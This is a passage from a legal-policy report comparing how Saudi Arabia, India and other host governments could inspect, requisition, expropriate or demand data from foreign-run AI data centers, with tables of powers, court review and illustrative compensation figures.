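Cloud providers must register separately under CST's *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations* (2023). Owning a data center does not by itself make a company a cloud provider. Al Tamimi & Company's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia* notes that the rules cover services to subscribers in the kingdom but do not clearly distinguish between types of provider. It is unclear whether a California laboratory that rents processors in Riyadh to serve customers in Europe counts as a subscriber in Saudi Arabia.

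Two definitions in the telecommunications law could also help an operator resist an order. A "service provider" is a registered or licensed company that serves "the public", which may not describe the operator of a data hall with a single private tenant. The definition of information technology excludes data, so the law regulates the machines that store model weights more clearly than the weights themselves. Neither argument is certain to succeed, since registration is evidence that CST regards the company as a provider.

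### What the regulator and the minister can order

The detail is in CST's *Implementing Regulations of the Telecommunications and Information Technology Law* (2022). The table combines these regulations with the law itself.

| Power | When officials can use it | Main limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Demand data or documents (Regulations, Art. 2) | CST thinks them necessary to enforce the rules | None on who must answer: "any other person" is included |
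| Connect a provider's systems to CST's (Regulations, Art. 3) | CST requests it | None; CST chooses the form and duration |
| Issue a binding order to do or stop something (Regulations, Arts. 4 and 8) | A dispute, situation or incident | 15 to 30 days for the provider to comment on a draft |
| Inspect a site and copy its databases (Law, Art. 25) | The site belongs to a licensed company or a suspected violator | Business hours only |
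| Suspend a service as a precaution (Regulations, Arts. 83 and 84) | Harm to a user, a crime or any breach of registration terms, among other grounds | Stated reasons and a time limit |
| Cancel or suspend a registration (Regulations, Art. 7) | The company's activities endanger security or the public interest, among other grounds | CST must keep essential services going |
| Compel a provider to supply services (Law, Art. 38) | "Exigent circumstances" | Only as far as the public interest requires |

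The duty to connect systems is unusually broad. CST might want only a live feed of outages or electricity use, but the wording would also allow a more intrusive connection. It would not allow one that decrypts the tenant's files.

CST's binding orders are the nearest equivalent to a security direction. They can concern a single incident, whereas the comparable UAE power refers to general instructions. They are poorly suited to a crisis because they require a comment period of at least 15 days, with no express exception for urgent cases. Officials who need to act faster could try Article 103 of the regulations, which requires a provider to meet technical requirements for its network and systems under "relevant orders and directives" by whatever deadline CST sets. Article 103 does not identify who may issue those orders, so it might also give effect to demands from security agencies.

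Under the telecommunications rules, inspectors need no judicial warrant and can bring security agencies with them. Article 81 of the regulations allows them to inspect electronically and to seize equipment and data. CST holds seized items until the case ends and, if the violation is upheld, may destroy them or send them abroad at the offender's expense. Obstructing inspectors can lead to a fine of up to 25 million riyals (about $6.7 million) or suspension of the service. A penalty takes effect when the company receives notice of it.

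Any breach of the registration terms can be enough to justify a "precautionary" suspension, which is a lower bar than the word suggests. CST could also act against the carriers that connect a data center, as the Saudi regulator threatened to do over BlackBerry's messaging service in 2010.

Article 38 may be the most expensive power in the statute for an AI company. In exigent circumstances, it allows the communications minister to make a provider supply specific information-technology services "at no cost" and share its resources. The law neither defines exigent circumstances nor requires an emergency declaration. Processing data is an information-technology service, so the article could cover computing time, although the drafters may have been thinking of free phone calls after a disaster. If the minister demanded half of the hypothetical hall's 64,000 GPUs for 30 days, the computing time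 would be worth about $46 million at the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The operator could cite Article 18 of the Basic Law in response, but would first have to persuade a court that computing time is property. The UAE's martial law at least gives an operator in the same position two compensation clauses to cite. Article 38 weighs against a claim for compensation.

The telecommunications law gives no express power to take over a provider's management. The continuity provision in Article 11(2) of the regulations comes close when a provider wants to give up its registration without a proper plan for its customers. CST may then take the "necessary measures" and help transfer the provider's users and assets to another company that CST chooses. The translation uses the verb "facilitate", which suggests that CST would help with a sale rather than force one, and the article sets no price.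 But if the US government told a US operator to leave quickly, the operator's servers could be included in such a transfer.

### Prosecutors, security agencies and foreign orders

Article 40 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law protects communications except in cases set out by law, and the exceptions are broad. Under the Criminal Procedure Law of 2013, the head of the Public Prosecution can authorize officials to monitor and record telephone calls for renewable periods of up to ten days if this would help to investigate a crime. The authorization must give reasons, but it comes from a prosecutor rather than a judge. The Public Prosecution has reported directly to the king since 2017.

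The 2017 counter-terrorism law grants broader powers. It allows the Public Prosecution and the Presidency of State Security, the main domestic security agency, to obtain information, monitor communications and search premises without first going to court. It defines terrorism to include acts meant to disturb public order or endanger national unity, even if they are nonviolent, so an operator could receive a demand because of what a customer published.

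Confidentiality rules do not block such demands. Article 23 of the telecommunications law bars a provider from disclosing a user's information and documents without consent, and its definition of "user" includes companies. An AI laboratory could rely on this against a landlord or competitor seeking its information, but the article is subject to other statutory provisions. Article 32 covers intercepted messages only on public networks, so it would not apply to data moving between processors inside the data hall.

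The Personal Data Protection Law adds little. It allows public bodies to process personal data without consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements, and allows companies to disclose data to them on similar grounds.

A US operator could also receive conflicting orders from Washington and Riyadh. In 2020, the National Cybersecurity Authority drafted controls that would have barred cloud providers from complying with foreign laws that conflict with Saudi rules on cybersecurity and data, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia’s Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*. Digital Policy Alert's *Data localisation requirements in Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* lists the controls as adopted in February 2021. If the adopted version kept that prohibition, a US warrant for data stored in Riyadh could require the operator to violate the controls.

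### Taking land and buildings

In September 2025, Saudi Arabia issued a new law on taking real estate. It replaced a 2003 statute and came into force on 17 January 2026, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia’s Expropriation Law takes effect today* (2026). The newspaper Okaz reported that the 2003 law still governs cases that officials approved before that date.

The new law permits permanent expropriation and temporary possession, which is a form of requisition. Both require a public interest, which Article 5 defines as a general benefit, or the prevention of public harm, that outweighs private interests (Argaam's *Details of Real Estate Expropriation for Public Benefit Law* (2025) gives a summary). Anani and Alwazani, in *Saudi Arabia’s 2025 Expropriation Law*, list national security and defense works among the qualifying projects, and the cabinet can add others. They describe the procedure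 for expropriation as follows:

1. The body that wants the property secures a budget and applies to the State Properties General Authority. A committee reviews the application, and the authority's governor decides within 60 days.
2. The decision is published, and the applicant has 60 days to record what is on the site, with drawings and photographs.
3. Three independent accredited valuers assess the property. The authority sets the compensation within 90 days of receiving the inventory.
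4. Payment, handover and the transfer of title follow within 90 days of the submission of the payment documents.

The four periods total 300 days, so the procedure suits a planned military campus better than a crisis. The owner receives the market value plus 20%, and damages for harm that the procedure causes. Greenberg Traurig's *Saudi Arabia's New Expropriation Law* (2025) adds that officials may not evict anyone before payment. If payment is more than three years late, the owner can request a new valuation, which cannot reduce the amount.

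For temporary possession, the state pays the rental value plus 20%, as well as damages. Possession is limited to three years, with one possible extension. Greenberg Traurig says the extension requires the owner's consent as well as official approval, while Anani and Alwazani mention only the committee's approval. If consent is required, an owner who refuses it could make the government choose between leaving and buying the property after three years.

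None of this gives the state an express right to chips, because the law covers only real estate. Valuers might treat built-in cooling and electrical equipment as part of the building, but server racks are easier to remove. Officials who took possession of a data hall would still control access to it, so they could stop the racks from being removed.

### What the Board of Grievances can review

Challenges to government decisions go to the Board of Grievances, a separate system of administrative courts. Under its 2007 statute, these courts can annul final administrative decisions that exceed an official's authority, break the law or misuse power. They can also award compensation and hear disputes over government contracts. The courts cannot hear cases about acts of sovereignty, which the statute does not define.

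An inspection, a suspension or a demand for free computing time under Article 38 looks like an ordinary administrative decision, even if the official who made it cites national security. The king's declaration of war or an emergency is almost certainly an act of sovereignty, and urgent measures under Article 62 probably are too. A minister's decision to take a particular building to carry out a royal order is harder to classify. The owner could accept the royal order and challenge only the choice of building or the amount of compensation, but a court might refuse to separate those questions from the order.

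Under the telecommunications law, where a company appeals also depends on the type of decision. A company penalized by CST's violations committee can appeal to the Administrative Court, which is part of the Board, within 30 days of the penalty. It can appeal CST's other decisions to the communications minister under Article 29, although he may already have approved the policy behind them.

### A 200-megawatt hall owned by Humain

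Suppose Humain owns the hall, and the operator and tenant are American as before. The crown prince, who is also prime minister, chairs both Humain and the sovereign wealth fund that owns it. The Saudi government could therefore probably get an inspection or a delay just by asking, as the UAE government could with Stargate UAE's landlord.

Humain's ownership could also weaken the foreign companies' claims if the state took the building. The expropriation law does not apply to real estate that belongs to the state or its agencies, the newspaper Okaz reported when the law appeared. The law also requires officials to use suitable state property before they take anyone else's. Humain is a company with its own legal personality, so its building may not count as state property. If it does, officials would have a reason to choose it first.

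That classification affects whether tenants can claim compensation. If the law applies, it compensates tenants, lawful users and other people whom the taking harms, according to Anani and Alwazani. The AI laboratory might then have a direct claim, which the UAE's martial law does not clearly give it. If the hall is state property, the statute does not protect the laboratory or the operator, and they must rely on their contracts, or on Article 18 of the Basic Law for any equipment they own.

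Even if the law applies, the payment could be less than the revenue the companies lose. At an illustrative $100 a month for each kilowatt of capacity, the hall would rent for $20 million a month. The state would pay $144 million for six months of temporary possession, including the 20% supplement. Renting out the GPUs for the same six months would have brought in about $560 million. The right to damages might cover some of the difference, but the companies would have to show that lost computing revenue counts as damage from the possession of a building.

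The tenants would be better protected if a private developer owned the hall, because the expropriation law would plainly apply and officials would first have to establish that no state-owned site was suitable. Whoever owned the hall, the king could bypass the statute by royal order, and the Board of Grievances might then decline to hear the claim. The tenants would still have a right under Article 43 of the Basic Law to bring their grievance to the king.

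## What may India order, enter or take?

India has the clearest takeover powers of the three countries, but they apply to telecommunications networks, which probably don't include ordinary AI data centers. Officials have firmer powers over data. The Information Technology Act (IT Act) covers any computer in the country and lets them demand stored files, decryption and technical help without a judge's approval or an emergency declaration. Older laws let them requisition the building if they pay for it, but no general statute clearly lets them requisition the chips outside a disaster.

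### Two powers to take over a network

India Code's *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023) contains the official text of both takeover powers. Both powers came into force on 26 June 2024, according to AZB & Partners' *Staggered Enforcement of the Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2024).

| | Temporary possession, Section 20(1)(a) | Control and management, Section 21(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The central government, a state government, or an officer whom either specially authorizes | The central government |
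| Trigger | A public emergency, including disaster management, or public safety | National security, friendly relations with foreign states, or war |
| Whose network | An "authorised entity's" | Anyone's |
| What officials may do | Take possession of a service or network | Run it, suspend it, or entrust it to a central authority |
| Duration | As rules prescribe | Not stated |
| Compensation | Not stated | Not stated |
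| Written reasons | No duty stated | No duty stated |
| Publication | Official Gazette | Official Gazette |

Neither section gives the operator a hearing or a special appeal. The duty to publish is the main procedural safeguard, since it rules out a secret takeover.

Neither power depends on a proclamation of emergency under the constitution. The Supreme Court interpreted "public emergency" in two cases under the Telegraph Act of 1885, which used the same phrase. In *PUCL v. Union of India* (1997), the court defined it as a sudden state of affairs that affects people at large and calls for immediate action. In *Hukam Chand Shyam Lal v. Union of India* (1976), which concerned telephones used for illegal speculation, it held that a purely economic emergency is not necessarily enough. Missile strikes on data centers would easily qualify, but a shortage of computing power for Indian companies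 probably would not.

The central government can act on looser grounds. It could cite friendly relations with foreign states to suspend a network whose tenant had angered a neighboring country, even if nobody in India was in danger. Section 21 does require the measures to be "necessary in the circumstances of the case", which gives a court a standard to apply.

The Telegraph Act already let governments take possession of licensed telegraphs, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas points out. It allowed this only while the emergency or the need for public safety lasted. The 2023 Act leaves the duration to rules, and no such rules were found. India Code lists rules on interception, suspension of services and critical infrastructure, but none on temporary possession. Its list is incomplete, however, as it also omits the network rules of July 2026.

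Indian courts have usually rejected the kind of argument an operator could make here, that officials cannot use Section 20(1)(a) until the rules exist. In *Surinder Singh v. Central Government* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a statutory power does not depend on the existence of rules unless the statute expressly provides for that. The word "temporary" may protect the operator better. In *Grahak Sanstha Manch v. State of Maharashtra* (1994), a case about requisitioned apartments, the court held that a requisition cannot last indefinitely.

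Under Section 12(6), a landowner whom the government forces to accept a telecommunications line can receive charges and compensation for damage. No similar clause covers a company that loses its entire network to the government, and the omission looks deliberate. Such a company would have to rely on the constitution to claim compensation.

### Is an AI data center a telecommunications network?

Section 2(s) defines a telecommunications network as a system of equipment or infrastructure "used or intended to be used for providing telecommunication services". A telecommunications service is "any service for telecommunication", and Section 2(p) defines telecommunication as sending or receiving messages by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems.

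The government could make a respectable case from these words. A customer sends a prompt over optical fiber, the servers process it, and an answer travels back. Both are messages, because Section 2(g) includes any "data stream, intelligence or information" sent through telecommunication. Section 2(p) still applies if messages undergo "computation or other processes" on the way. Inside the data hall, thousands of optical links carry data between the processors, and the operator charges the tenant for the whole system.

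The operator has the better argument. A telecommunications company processes a message to deliver it, whereas an AI data center receives a message to compute something new. The words on computation cover processing "in the course of" transmission, such as compression or routing. They fit a model's answer poorly, because the answer is a different message from the prompt, and they fit a training run even less well, because most of its traffic never leaves the building.

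The broad reading would also have the odd effect of making it a crime for banks and web-hosting companies to process customers' data over a cable without the central government's authorization. Section 3(1) requires that authorization for anyone who provides a telecommunications service or runs a network, and Section 42(1) punishes those who do either without it by up to three years in prison. Courts generally resolve real doubt about the scope of an offense in favor of the accused.

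Official statements support the same reading, though less firmly. According to AZB & Partners, the information technology minister said in December 2023 that the Act does not regulate services delivered over the internet, such as messaging apps. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas described his assurance as only verbal, with official clarification still to come. A court would not have to follow the assurance, whether or not it was only verbal.

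### What the 2026 rules cover

The July 2026 rules are stronger evidence, because the government could have created an authorization for data centers and did not. Khaitan & Co (2026) describe six categories of network authorization. The closest is for cloud-hosted telecommunication networks, meaning a phone or internet company's software and equipment that run in a data center. The firm concludes that this category does not expressly cover ordinary hosting of other workloads, which would need separate assessment.

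A single customer can still bring a data center within the category. The Department of Telecommunications' *Cloud-Hosted Telecommunication Network Provider Authorisation* extends the authorization to physical infrastructure, including buildings, that houses an authorized company's cloud-hosted equipment. A landlord that rented one room to a mobile carrier for such equipment would probably need the authorization and become an authorized entity. Officials could then take possession of the carrier's network under Section 20(1)(a). The AI racks in the next room would not belong to that network, but shared power, cooling and entrances could make them hard to separate from it.

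The inspection powers create a similar problem. Outlook Business' *Govt bars communication infra providers from sharing data outside India* reports that officials may inspect network sites, including those on a user's premises, and may skip prior notice if they consider immediate action necessary or expedient in the public interest. The auditing agency may not demand information whose disclosure would harm a user's competitive position. An AI laboratory that counted as a user could cite this limit to protect its model weights. A landlord could avoid much of the uncertainty by putting telecommunications customers in a separate building, under a separate company.

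India's rules on private networks might also give officials powers over a data center. The captive-service rules of June 2026 subject networks that organizations use internally to inspections, interception systems and limits on remote access, according to JSA's *Telecommunications authorisation regime, 2026* (2026). A cluster's internal wiring resembles such a network in some respects. But the operator rents the cluster to somebody else, and the specific categories that JSA describes mostly concern radio and satellite links. Both points suggest that the rules don't cover clusters, though a catch-all category, "captive general services", leaves some doubt.

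The Department of Telecommunications (2026) brought the authorization requirement into force only on 23 June 2026, two years after the takeover powers. Before then, no company could hold an authorization under Section 3, so on a literal reading Section 20(1)(a) applied to no one. Companies with older licenses can keep them for the remaining term, or for five years if the license has no end date. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Terms and Conditions for Migration) Rules, 2026* (2026) call these companies "licensees" until they move to the new system, which suggests they are not yet authorized entities.

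The gap may have no practical effect. Section 60 of the 2023 Act repeals the Telegraph Act, but the commencement notices of June 2024, July 2024 and June 2026 do not mention Section 60. Unless another notice has brought it into force, the government can still use the 1885 power against older licensees.

### The cost of staying outside the Act

Section 14(4) gives authorized entities a protection that an AI data center would probably lack. State governments, municipalities and other public bodies may not seal, block access to or forcibly shut down an authorized entity's network without permission from an officer authorized by the central government, unless the action is necessary to deal with a natural disaster or public emergency. If a city sealed a building over a fire-safety dispute, a mobile carrier inside could invoke Section 14(4), but the operator of an AI data center would have to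 go to court under general law.

The operator would be in the worst position if a court held that its data center was a network that needed an authorization the operator did not have. Section 21(f) would apply, because it covers anyone's network. Officials could also search the building under Section 43 and take possession of the unauthorized equipment. Section 14(4) would not protect the operator.

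Even if the hall is not a network, Section 21(a) may let the central government direct how the operator uses some of its equipment. Section 2(q) defines telecommunications equipment as anything that "may be or is being used" for telecommunication, and does not require it to be part of a network. Switches and routers plainly qualify, and servers with network cards arguably do. The government could order the operator to disconnect a tenant or remove a foreign supplier's switches. Willful disobedience carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 20 million rupees (a little over $200,000), or both. But because this power concerns the use of equipment, it would be a weak basis for the government to run the operator's business.

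The central government can also declare a network critical telecommunications infrastructure under Section 22(3) if its disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety. Agrawal (2024) reported in *Critical telecom infra rules come into effect* that officials may then inspect the network's hardware, software and data. The declaration does not itself transfer possession or control. Like the takeover powers, this power applies only to telecommunications networks, so the government would need the IT Act to impose similar duties on an AI data center.

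### Orders for data and technical help

The definition of a network matters much less when officials want information. The table covers the main powers. The BNSS is the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, India's 2023 criminal procedure code.

| Power | Who approves it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept messages or require their disclosure (Telecommunications Act, s. 20(2)(a)) | Central or state home secretary | 60 days an order, 180 in total |
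| Suspend a telecommunications service (Telecommunications Act, s. 20(2)(b)) | Central or state home secretary | 15 days an order |
| Intercept, monitor or decrypt information in any computer (IT Act, s. 69) | Central or state home secretary | 60 days an order, 180 in total |
| Collect traffic data (IT Act, s. 69B) | The top official in the information technology ministry | Cybersecurity purposes |
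| Demand information or give directions (IT Act, s. 70B) | CERT-In, the national cyber-incident agency | The agency's cybersecurity functions |
| Order someone to produce documents or devices (BNSS, s. 94) | A court or the head of a police station | A need in an investigation or trial |

None of these powers requires approval from a judge, although police may ask a court for a production order. Committees of senior officials review interception and suspension. In urgent cases, senior agency officers can start an interception and seek approval afterward.

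Section 20(2)(a) of the Telecommunications Act covers messages that a telecommunications service or network carries or receives. An order under it would normally go to the carrier that connects the data center. Officials can demand disclosure "in intelligible format", but a carrier that transports encrypted traffic usually has no key to decrypt it. An order under Section 20(2)(b) could cut the data center's outside connections while leaving its machines running.

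Section 69 of the IT Act is the most important access power for an AI laboratory. It covers information stored in any computer as well as messages in transit, and the Act defines information to include data, software and computer programs. Model weights fit that definition. The government can use the power on grounds that include national security, public order and the investigation of any offense. Whoever is in charge of the computer must provide access and technical help, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

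The 2009 rules under Section 69 require intermediaries, including hosting companies, to decrypt data only if they encrypted it themselves or hold the key. If the laboratory keeps its keys in California, the US operator in India can lawfully hand over an encrypted file without decrypting it. The laboratory could receive its own order if it counted as a person in charge of the computer, but that order would be difficult to enforce in California.

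Section 70B expressly covers data centers. In April 2022, CERT-In used it to order data centers and cloud providers, among others, to report cyber incidents within six hours, keep system logs for 180 days and keep customers' details for five years. Companies must also act or provide help when CERT-In requires it for a cyber incident. CERT-In could use this security power to make an operator isolate infected servers, but could not easily use it to demand computing time for an unrelated purpose.

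Section 70 allows the central or a state government to declare a computer a "protected system" if it affects infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, health or safety. The government may then decide in writing who may access it, and anyone who does so without authorization faces up to ten years in prison. The government has used this power on private companies' systems, including those of HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank in 2022. A data hall that ran fraud detection for Indian banks would be a plausible candidate, but a hall that only trained models for a US laboratory would be a poor one because India would lose little if it stopped.

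If the government designated such a hall, it could in principle refuse access to the operator's own foreign engineers. The operator would keep formal control of the business but might be unable to run it as before. AZB & Partners note that one network could be critical infrastructure under both the Telecommunications Act and the IT Act, with overlapping security duties.

Section 36 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also lets the central government require information from intermediaries and from companies that decide how to process personal data. The 2025 rules list state security among the purposes for such demands and let officials forbid the recipient to tell anyone about them. Under the timetable published in November 2025, these provisions take effect in May 2027. Section 36 allows demands only for the Act's purposes, so a laboratory could object to a demand for model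 weights that had no connection with personal data.

### Requisition of the building or the chips

The central government can requisition a data center building under the Requisitioning and Acquisition of Immovable Property Act of 1952. The requisition must serve a public purpose of the central government, and the owner or occupier normally has 15 days to object. The government can keep possession for up to 17 years. It must pay the rent the property would have earned, plus compensation for losses such as the cost of moving out and financial harm caused by the requisition. If the parties cannot agree on the amount, an arbitrator sets it.

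The 1952 law, like the Saudi expropriation law, covers only immovable property. It therefore gives officials no clear right to the servers, even if they could stop the operator from removing them.

The Disaster Management Act of 2005 comes closer to giving authorities power over computing. National, state and district authorities can requisition premises for rescue operations and "resources", defined to include manpower, services and materials, for a prompt response. An authority could argue that this covers GPUs, or computing time for flood forecasts after a cyclone. The need must arise from a disaster that exceeds the affected community's ability to cope, and the requisition must end when the need ends. The compensation section has formulas for premises and vehicles but none for services, so the operator would again have to rely on the constitution for payment.

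To take permanent ownership, the government would normally use the 2013 land-acquisition law, which requires it to pay the market value of the land and everything attached to it, plus another 100% of that value. If the land and building were worth an illustrative $1 billion, the owner would receive about $2 billion. An urgency clause for defense, national security and natural disasters lets officials take possession 30 days after giving notice, once they have paid 80% of the estimated compensation. A government that wanted to use the site for only a few months would have little reason to use this law.

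States can pass requisition laws too, and Maharashtra has one for land and buildings, so the rules in Mumbai may differ from those in Visakhapatnam. Officials can also put pressure on data centers through the Electricity Act of 2003, which lets regulators control the supply and use of power when they consider it necessary for efficient supply or fair distribution. They could cut a data center's allocation during a shortage.

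### Emergency powers under the constitution

The president can proclaim an emergency under Article 352 if war, external aggression or armed rebellion threatens India's security. The cabinet must first agree in writing. Each house of Parliament must approve the proclamation within a month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all its members, and renew its approval every six months. These checks are much tighter than those on the Saudi king. India has proclaimed a national emergency three times, in 1962, 1971 and 1975.

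An emergency proclamation lets the central government direct the states and lets Parliament legislate on matters normally reserved for them, but it does not itself authorize anyone to take a data center. During earlier wars, Parliament passed Defence of India Acts with broad requisition powers, but the last of these, from 1971, has lapsed.

The government could create a new power quickly through an ordinance, a temporary law that the president issues on the cabinet's advice when at least one house of Parliament is not sitting. An ordinance could expressly cover chips and computing time, and would not require an emergency. It lapses six weeks after Parliament reassembles unless Parliament replaces it with an act. The present gap therefore protects a tenant in India against officials acting under existing statutes, but much less against a cabinet in wartime.

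Article 300A of the constitution forbids the state to deprive any person, including a foreign company, of property except by authority of law. This protection continues in an emergency. The president can suspend court enforcement of most fundamental rights under Article 359, but that power applies only to a part of the constitution that does not include Article 300A. In *K.T. Plantation v. State of Karnataka* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a taking requires a public purpose and that Article 300A implies a right to claim compensation. The state would have to justify paying little or nothing, although the court did not promise full market value in every case. This ruling is the best guide to compensation where the Telecommunications Act is silent.

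### What Indian courts can review

An operator can challenge an order in a High Court under Article 226 of the constitution. Section 51 of the Telecommunications Act bars legal proceedings over acts done in good faith, which could block an ordinary claim for damages. The section cannot remove the High Courts' power to review government action, because the Supreme Court held in *L. Chandra Kumar v. Union of India* (1997) that this power is part of the constitution's basic structure.

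The operator would probably first argue that its hall is not a telecommunications network under the statute. A judge can decide that from the statute's definitions without second-guessing the government on security. If the operator won on this point, the order would fail however serious the threat was.

The court has more to decide when a challenge rests on proportionality. Under *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court's main privacy judgment, and related cases, a restriction on a fundamental right must have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a rational link to that aim. There must also be no less restrictive measure that would be adequate, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the court applied proportionality to internet shutdowns in Kashmir. It required the government to publish its orders and ruled out indefinite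 suspensions.

A US operator can use only part of this case law, because the freedom to carry on a business belongs to citizens and a company is not a citizen. The operator can still rely on equality before the law, which forbids arbitrary action against any person. Its Indian customers or shareholders could bring their own claims based on the freedom to carry on a business.

Secret evidence is the operator's largest practical problem. Government lawyers sometimes give judges a sealed envelope that the other side never sees. In *Digi Cable Network v. Union of India* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of a cable company's permission after the government refused it security clearance without disclosing the reasons. But in *Madhyamam Broadcasting v. Union of India* (2023), it overturned a ban on a television channel. The court held that the government must show that secrecy is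 necessary and proportionate, and should consider measures such as a redacted summary. Yet in 2025 the Delhi High Court relied on sealed material when it upheld the loss of security clearance by Celebi, a Turkish-owned airport-services company.

An operator could therefore get a hearing in India without learning the case against it. It would also need an interim order to keep the data center running during the lawsuit, and a judge who has read a secret intelligence report may be reluctant to grant one. Foreign investors may have a separate treaty claim, like those that followed the cancellation of the Antrix–Devas satellite contract, but the remedy is usually compensation rather than the return of the site.

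### A 200-megawatt hall in Visakhapatnam

If a private Indian developer owned the hall, and the operator and only tenant were American as before, officials would have less informal influence over the developer than over Stargate UAE's landlord or Humain. The developer would still need land, permits and electricity, but it would have more reason than they do to insist on a written order.

A police officer could use the criminal procedure code to order the US operator to produce the laboratory's customer logs for an investigation. To get the weights on security grounds, the central home secretary would most naturally issue an order under Section 69 of the IT Act. The operator would have to supply the stored files and any keys it controlled. Encryption with keys held outside India would protect the laboratory better than the operator's legal objections, which would be weak.

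A cyclone would strengthen the state's claim to the hall. The district authority could requisition part of the building for rescue work and might demand computing time as a service. If it took 5% of the hall's roughly 64,000 GPUs for two weeks, the rental value of that capacity would be about $2.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour. The operator would have no statutory formula for recovering that sum.

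In a war, the central government might want the whole cluster. Section 21(f) seems designed for this, but the operator could argue that a hall with one AI tenant provides no telecommunications service. The government could requisition the building under the 1952 law for about $120 million over six months, at the illustrative rent used for the Saudi hall. The operator would have to claim its lost GPU revenue, about $560 million, as financial loss due to the requisition. The 1952 law would not give officials the right to run the chips, so an ordinance would be the safer legal basis if they needed to run them.

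If the landlord also houses a mobile carrier's network, Indian officials could enter part of the site under the telecommunications rules and, in a public emergency, take possession of the carrier's network without relying on a disputed definition. The AI laboratory should therefore ask who else rents space in the building before it signs the lease.

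## How do the powers of other host governments compare?

Some democracies can legally take more from a data center than the smaller Gulf states can. In a crisis, France can requisition any goods and services, which would include chips and computing time, and Britain can requisition any kind of property without a firm duty to pay. The telecommunications laws of Bahrain and Oman mostly cover networks, which may not include AI data centers. The Gulf states are more unusual in their access powers, because they require operators to give security agencies permanent access to their networks. Gulf courts also seem less likely to stop a seizure.

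The table compares eight hosts. France is the EU example, partly because it hosts Gulf investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in a planned AI campus near Paris. Each row covers the country's most relevant emergency power, but the access column also covers ordinary law. "Not found" means we found no text, so the power may still exist.

| Host | Legal basis | Trigger | Does it name data centers? | Requisition or takeover | Access without a court order | Time limit | Compensation | Court review |
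|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Telecommunications Law, Art. 59 | National security or a general emergency | No: service providers | Takeover possible, but not express | Yes | Not found | Not found | Reportedly none |
| Bahrain | Telecommunications Law, Arts. 78–79 | Declared state of national safety or martial law | No: licensed operators | Requisition of networks, services and staff | Yes, through a permanent connection | Three months, unless the National Assembly renews the declaration | For any damage to the operator | Not stated |
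| Kuwait | Law 37 of 2014 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Oman | Telecommunications Regulatory Act, Arts. 37 and 45 | Emergency or disaster | No: networks, premises and equipment | Both | Yes, on public-order or moral grounds | "Temporarily" | For seizure; not stated for a call-up of networks | Not stated |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act, s. 266 | Public emergency or public safety | No: licensees and customer equipment | Both | Yes | None stated | "Adequate"; the minister sets it | The king's certificate settles whether an emergency exists |
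| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | No: any property | Requisition or confiscation | Yes, but a judicial commissioner approves most warrants | 30 days; 7 without Parliament's approval | Optional, subject to human-rights law | Yes |
| United States | Communications Act, s. 706(d) | Proclaimed war or threat of war | No: wire facilities | Government use or control | For some records and some foreign targets | Six months after the war or threat ends | Just compensation for use or control | Yes, including a suit for more money |
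| France | Defense Code | Present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities, among others | No: any goods or services | Requisition | Yes; the prime minister authorizes it | Until the need ends | For direct material loss | Yes, within 48 hours in urgent cases |

### Permanent access in Qatar, Bahrain and Oman

An operator that receives an access order knows what the government asked for and can object. With direct access, the agency takes the data it wants through its own connection, and the operator may never learn whose data it took.

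Qatar is the clearest reported case. Article 59 of its Telecommunications Law, as quoted in Global Network Initiative's *Qatar*, requires service providers to comply with the security authorities' national-security requirements and with government directions in a general emergency. This legal survey, which Vodafone first published in 2014 and updated in 2017, concludes that agencies could require a connection that the operator does not control or oversee. It reports no judicial oversight of these powers.

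The survey also considers it feasible that the government could take control of Vodafone's network under Article 59, but this power is unconfirmed. The survey infers it from a broad duty to comply, as the quoted wording does not mention taking control. The survey also does not mention that Qatar amended the law in 2017 to strengthen its regulator, as reported in Zawya's *Qatar telecommunications law amendments aim to strengthen CRA's executive powers*.

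Bahrain's law expressly gives the state power over operators' networks. In the translation that the kingdom's legislation commission, LLOC, published in 2024, Article 78 requires every licensed operator to provide, at its own expense, the equipment and software that security agencies need to enter its network. This duty applies in ordinary times. If the state declares martial law or a milder "state of national safety", Article 79 also lets it requisition the operator's services, networks and maintenance staff.

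Oman's law is broader and less tidy. The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Telecommunications Regulatory Act & Amendments* (2015), an unofficial translation, contains four relevant powers:

- Article 25 lets the regulator run a telecommunications system, or have a third party run it, after a major license ends.
- Article 37 lets the minister temporarily seize land, establishments, networks and equipment in an emergency.
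- Article 44 requires licensees to give security bodies access to their networks, much as in Bahrain.
- Article 45 lets the minister call up a licensee's networks and staff in a disaster.

Article 37 is worded broadly enough that it could cover an entire data center, and it doesn't require a declared emergency. But its chapter covers radio frequencies and, under Article 29, applies to radio equipment and systems that use the spectrum. The owner of a data hall connected only by fiber could argue that Article 37 doesn't apply to it. The minister could reply that the article's word "establishments" would serve no purpose if he could seize only radio equipment.

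Oman's separate emergency law of 2008 may matter more for chips. An emergency can be declared only by royal decree, according to Gulf News' *Qaboos decree defines extent of any Emergency Law declaration* (2008). The government must pay a reasonable amount for property it temporarily acquires, according to Oman Law Blog's *States of Emergency in Oman* (2009). As amended in March 2024, the law lets officials temporarily seize facilities, real estate and movable property, according to Mondaq's *Royal Decree 13/2024*. Mondaq presents disasters and epidemics as new grounds for an emergency, but Gulf News listed both in 2008. Oman also has a 2008 mobilization law, but we did not find its requisition terms.

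Encryption would normally limit what any agency could read over such a connection, but Article 48 of Oman's telecommunications law forbids encryption in telecommunications or between computer networks without a license from the minister. An AI laboratory planning to send encrypted model weights to a site in Oman would need to know whether the site's operator held this license.

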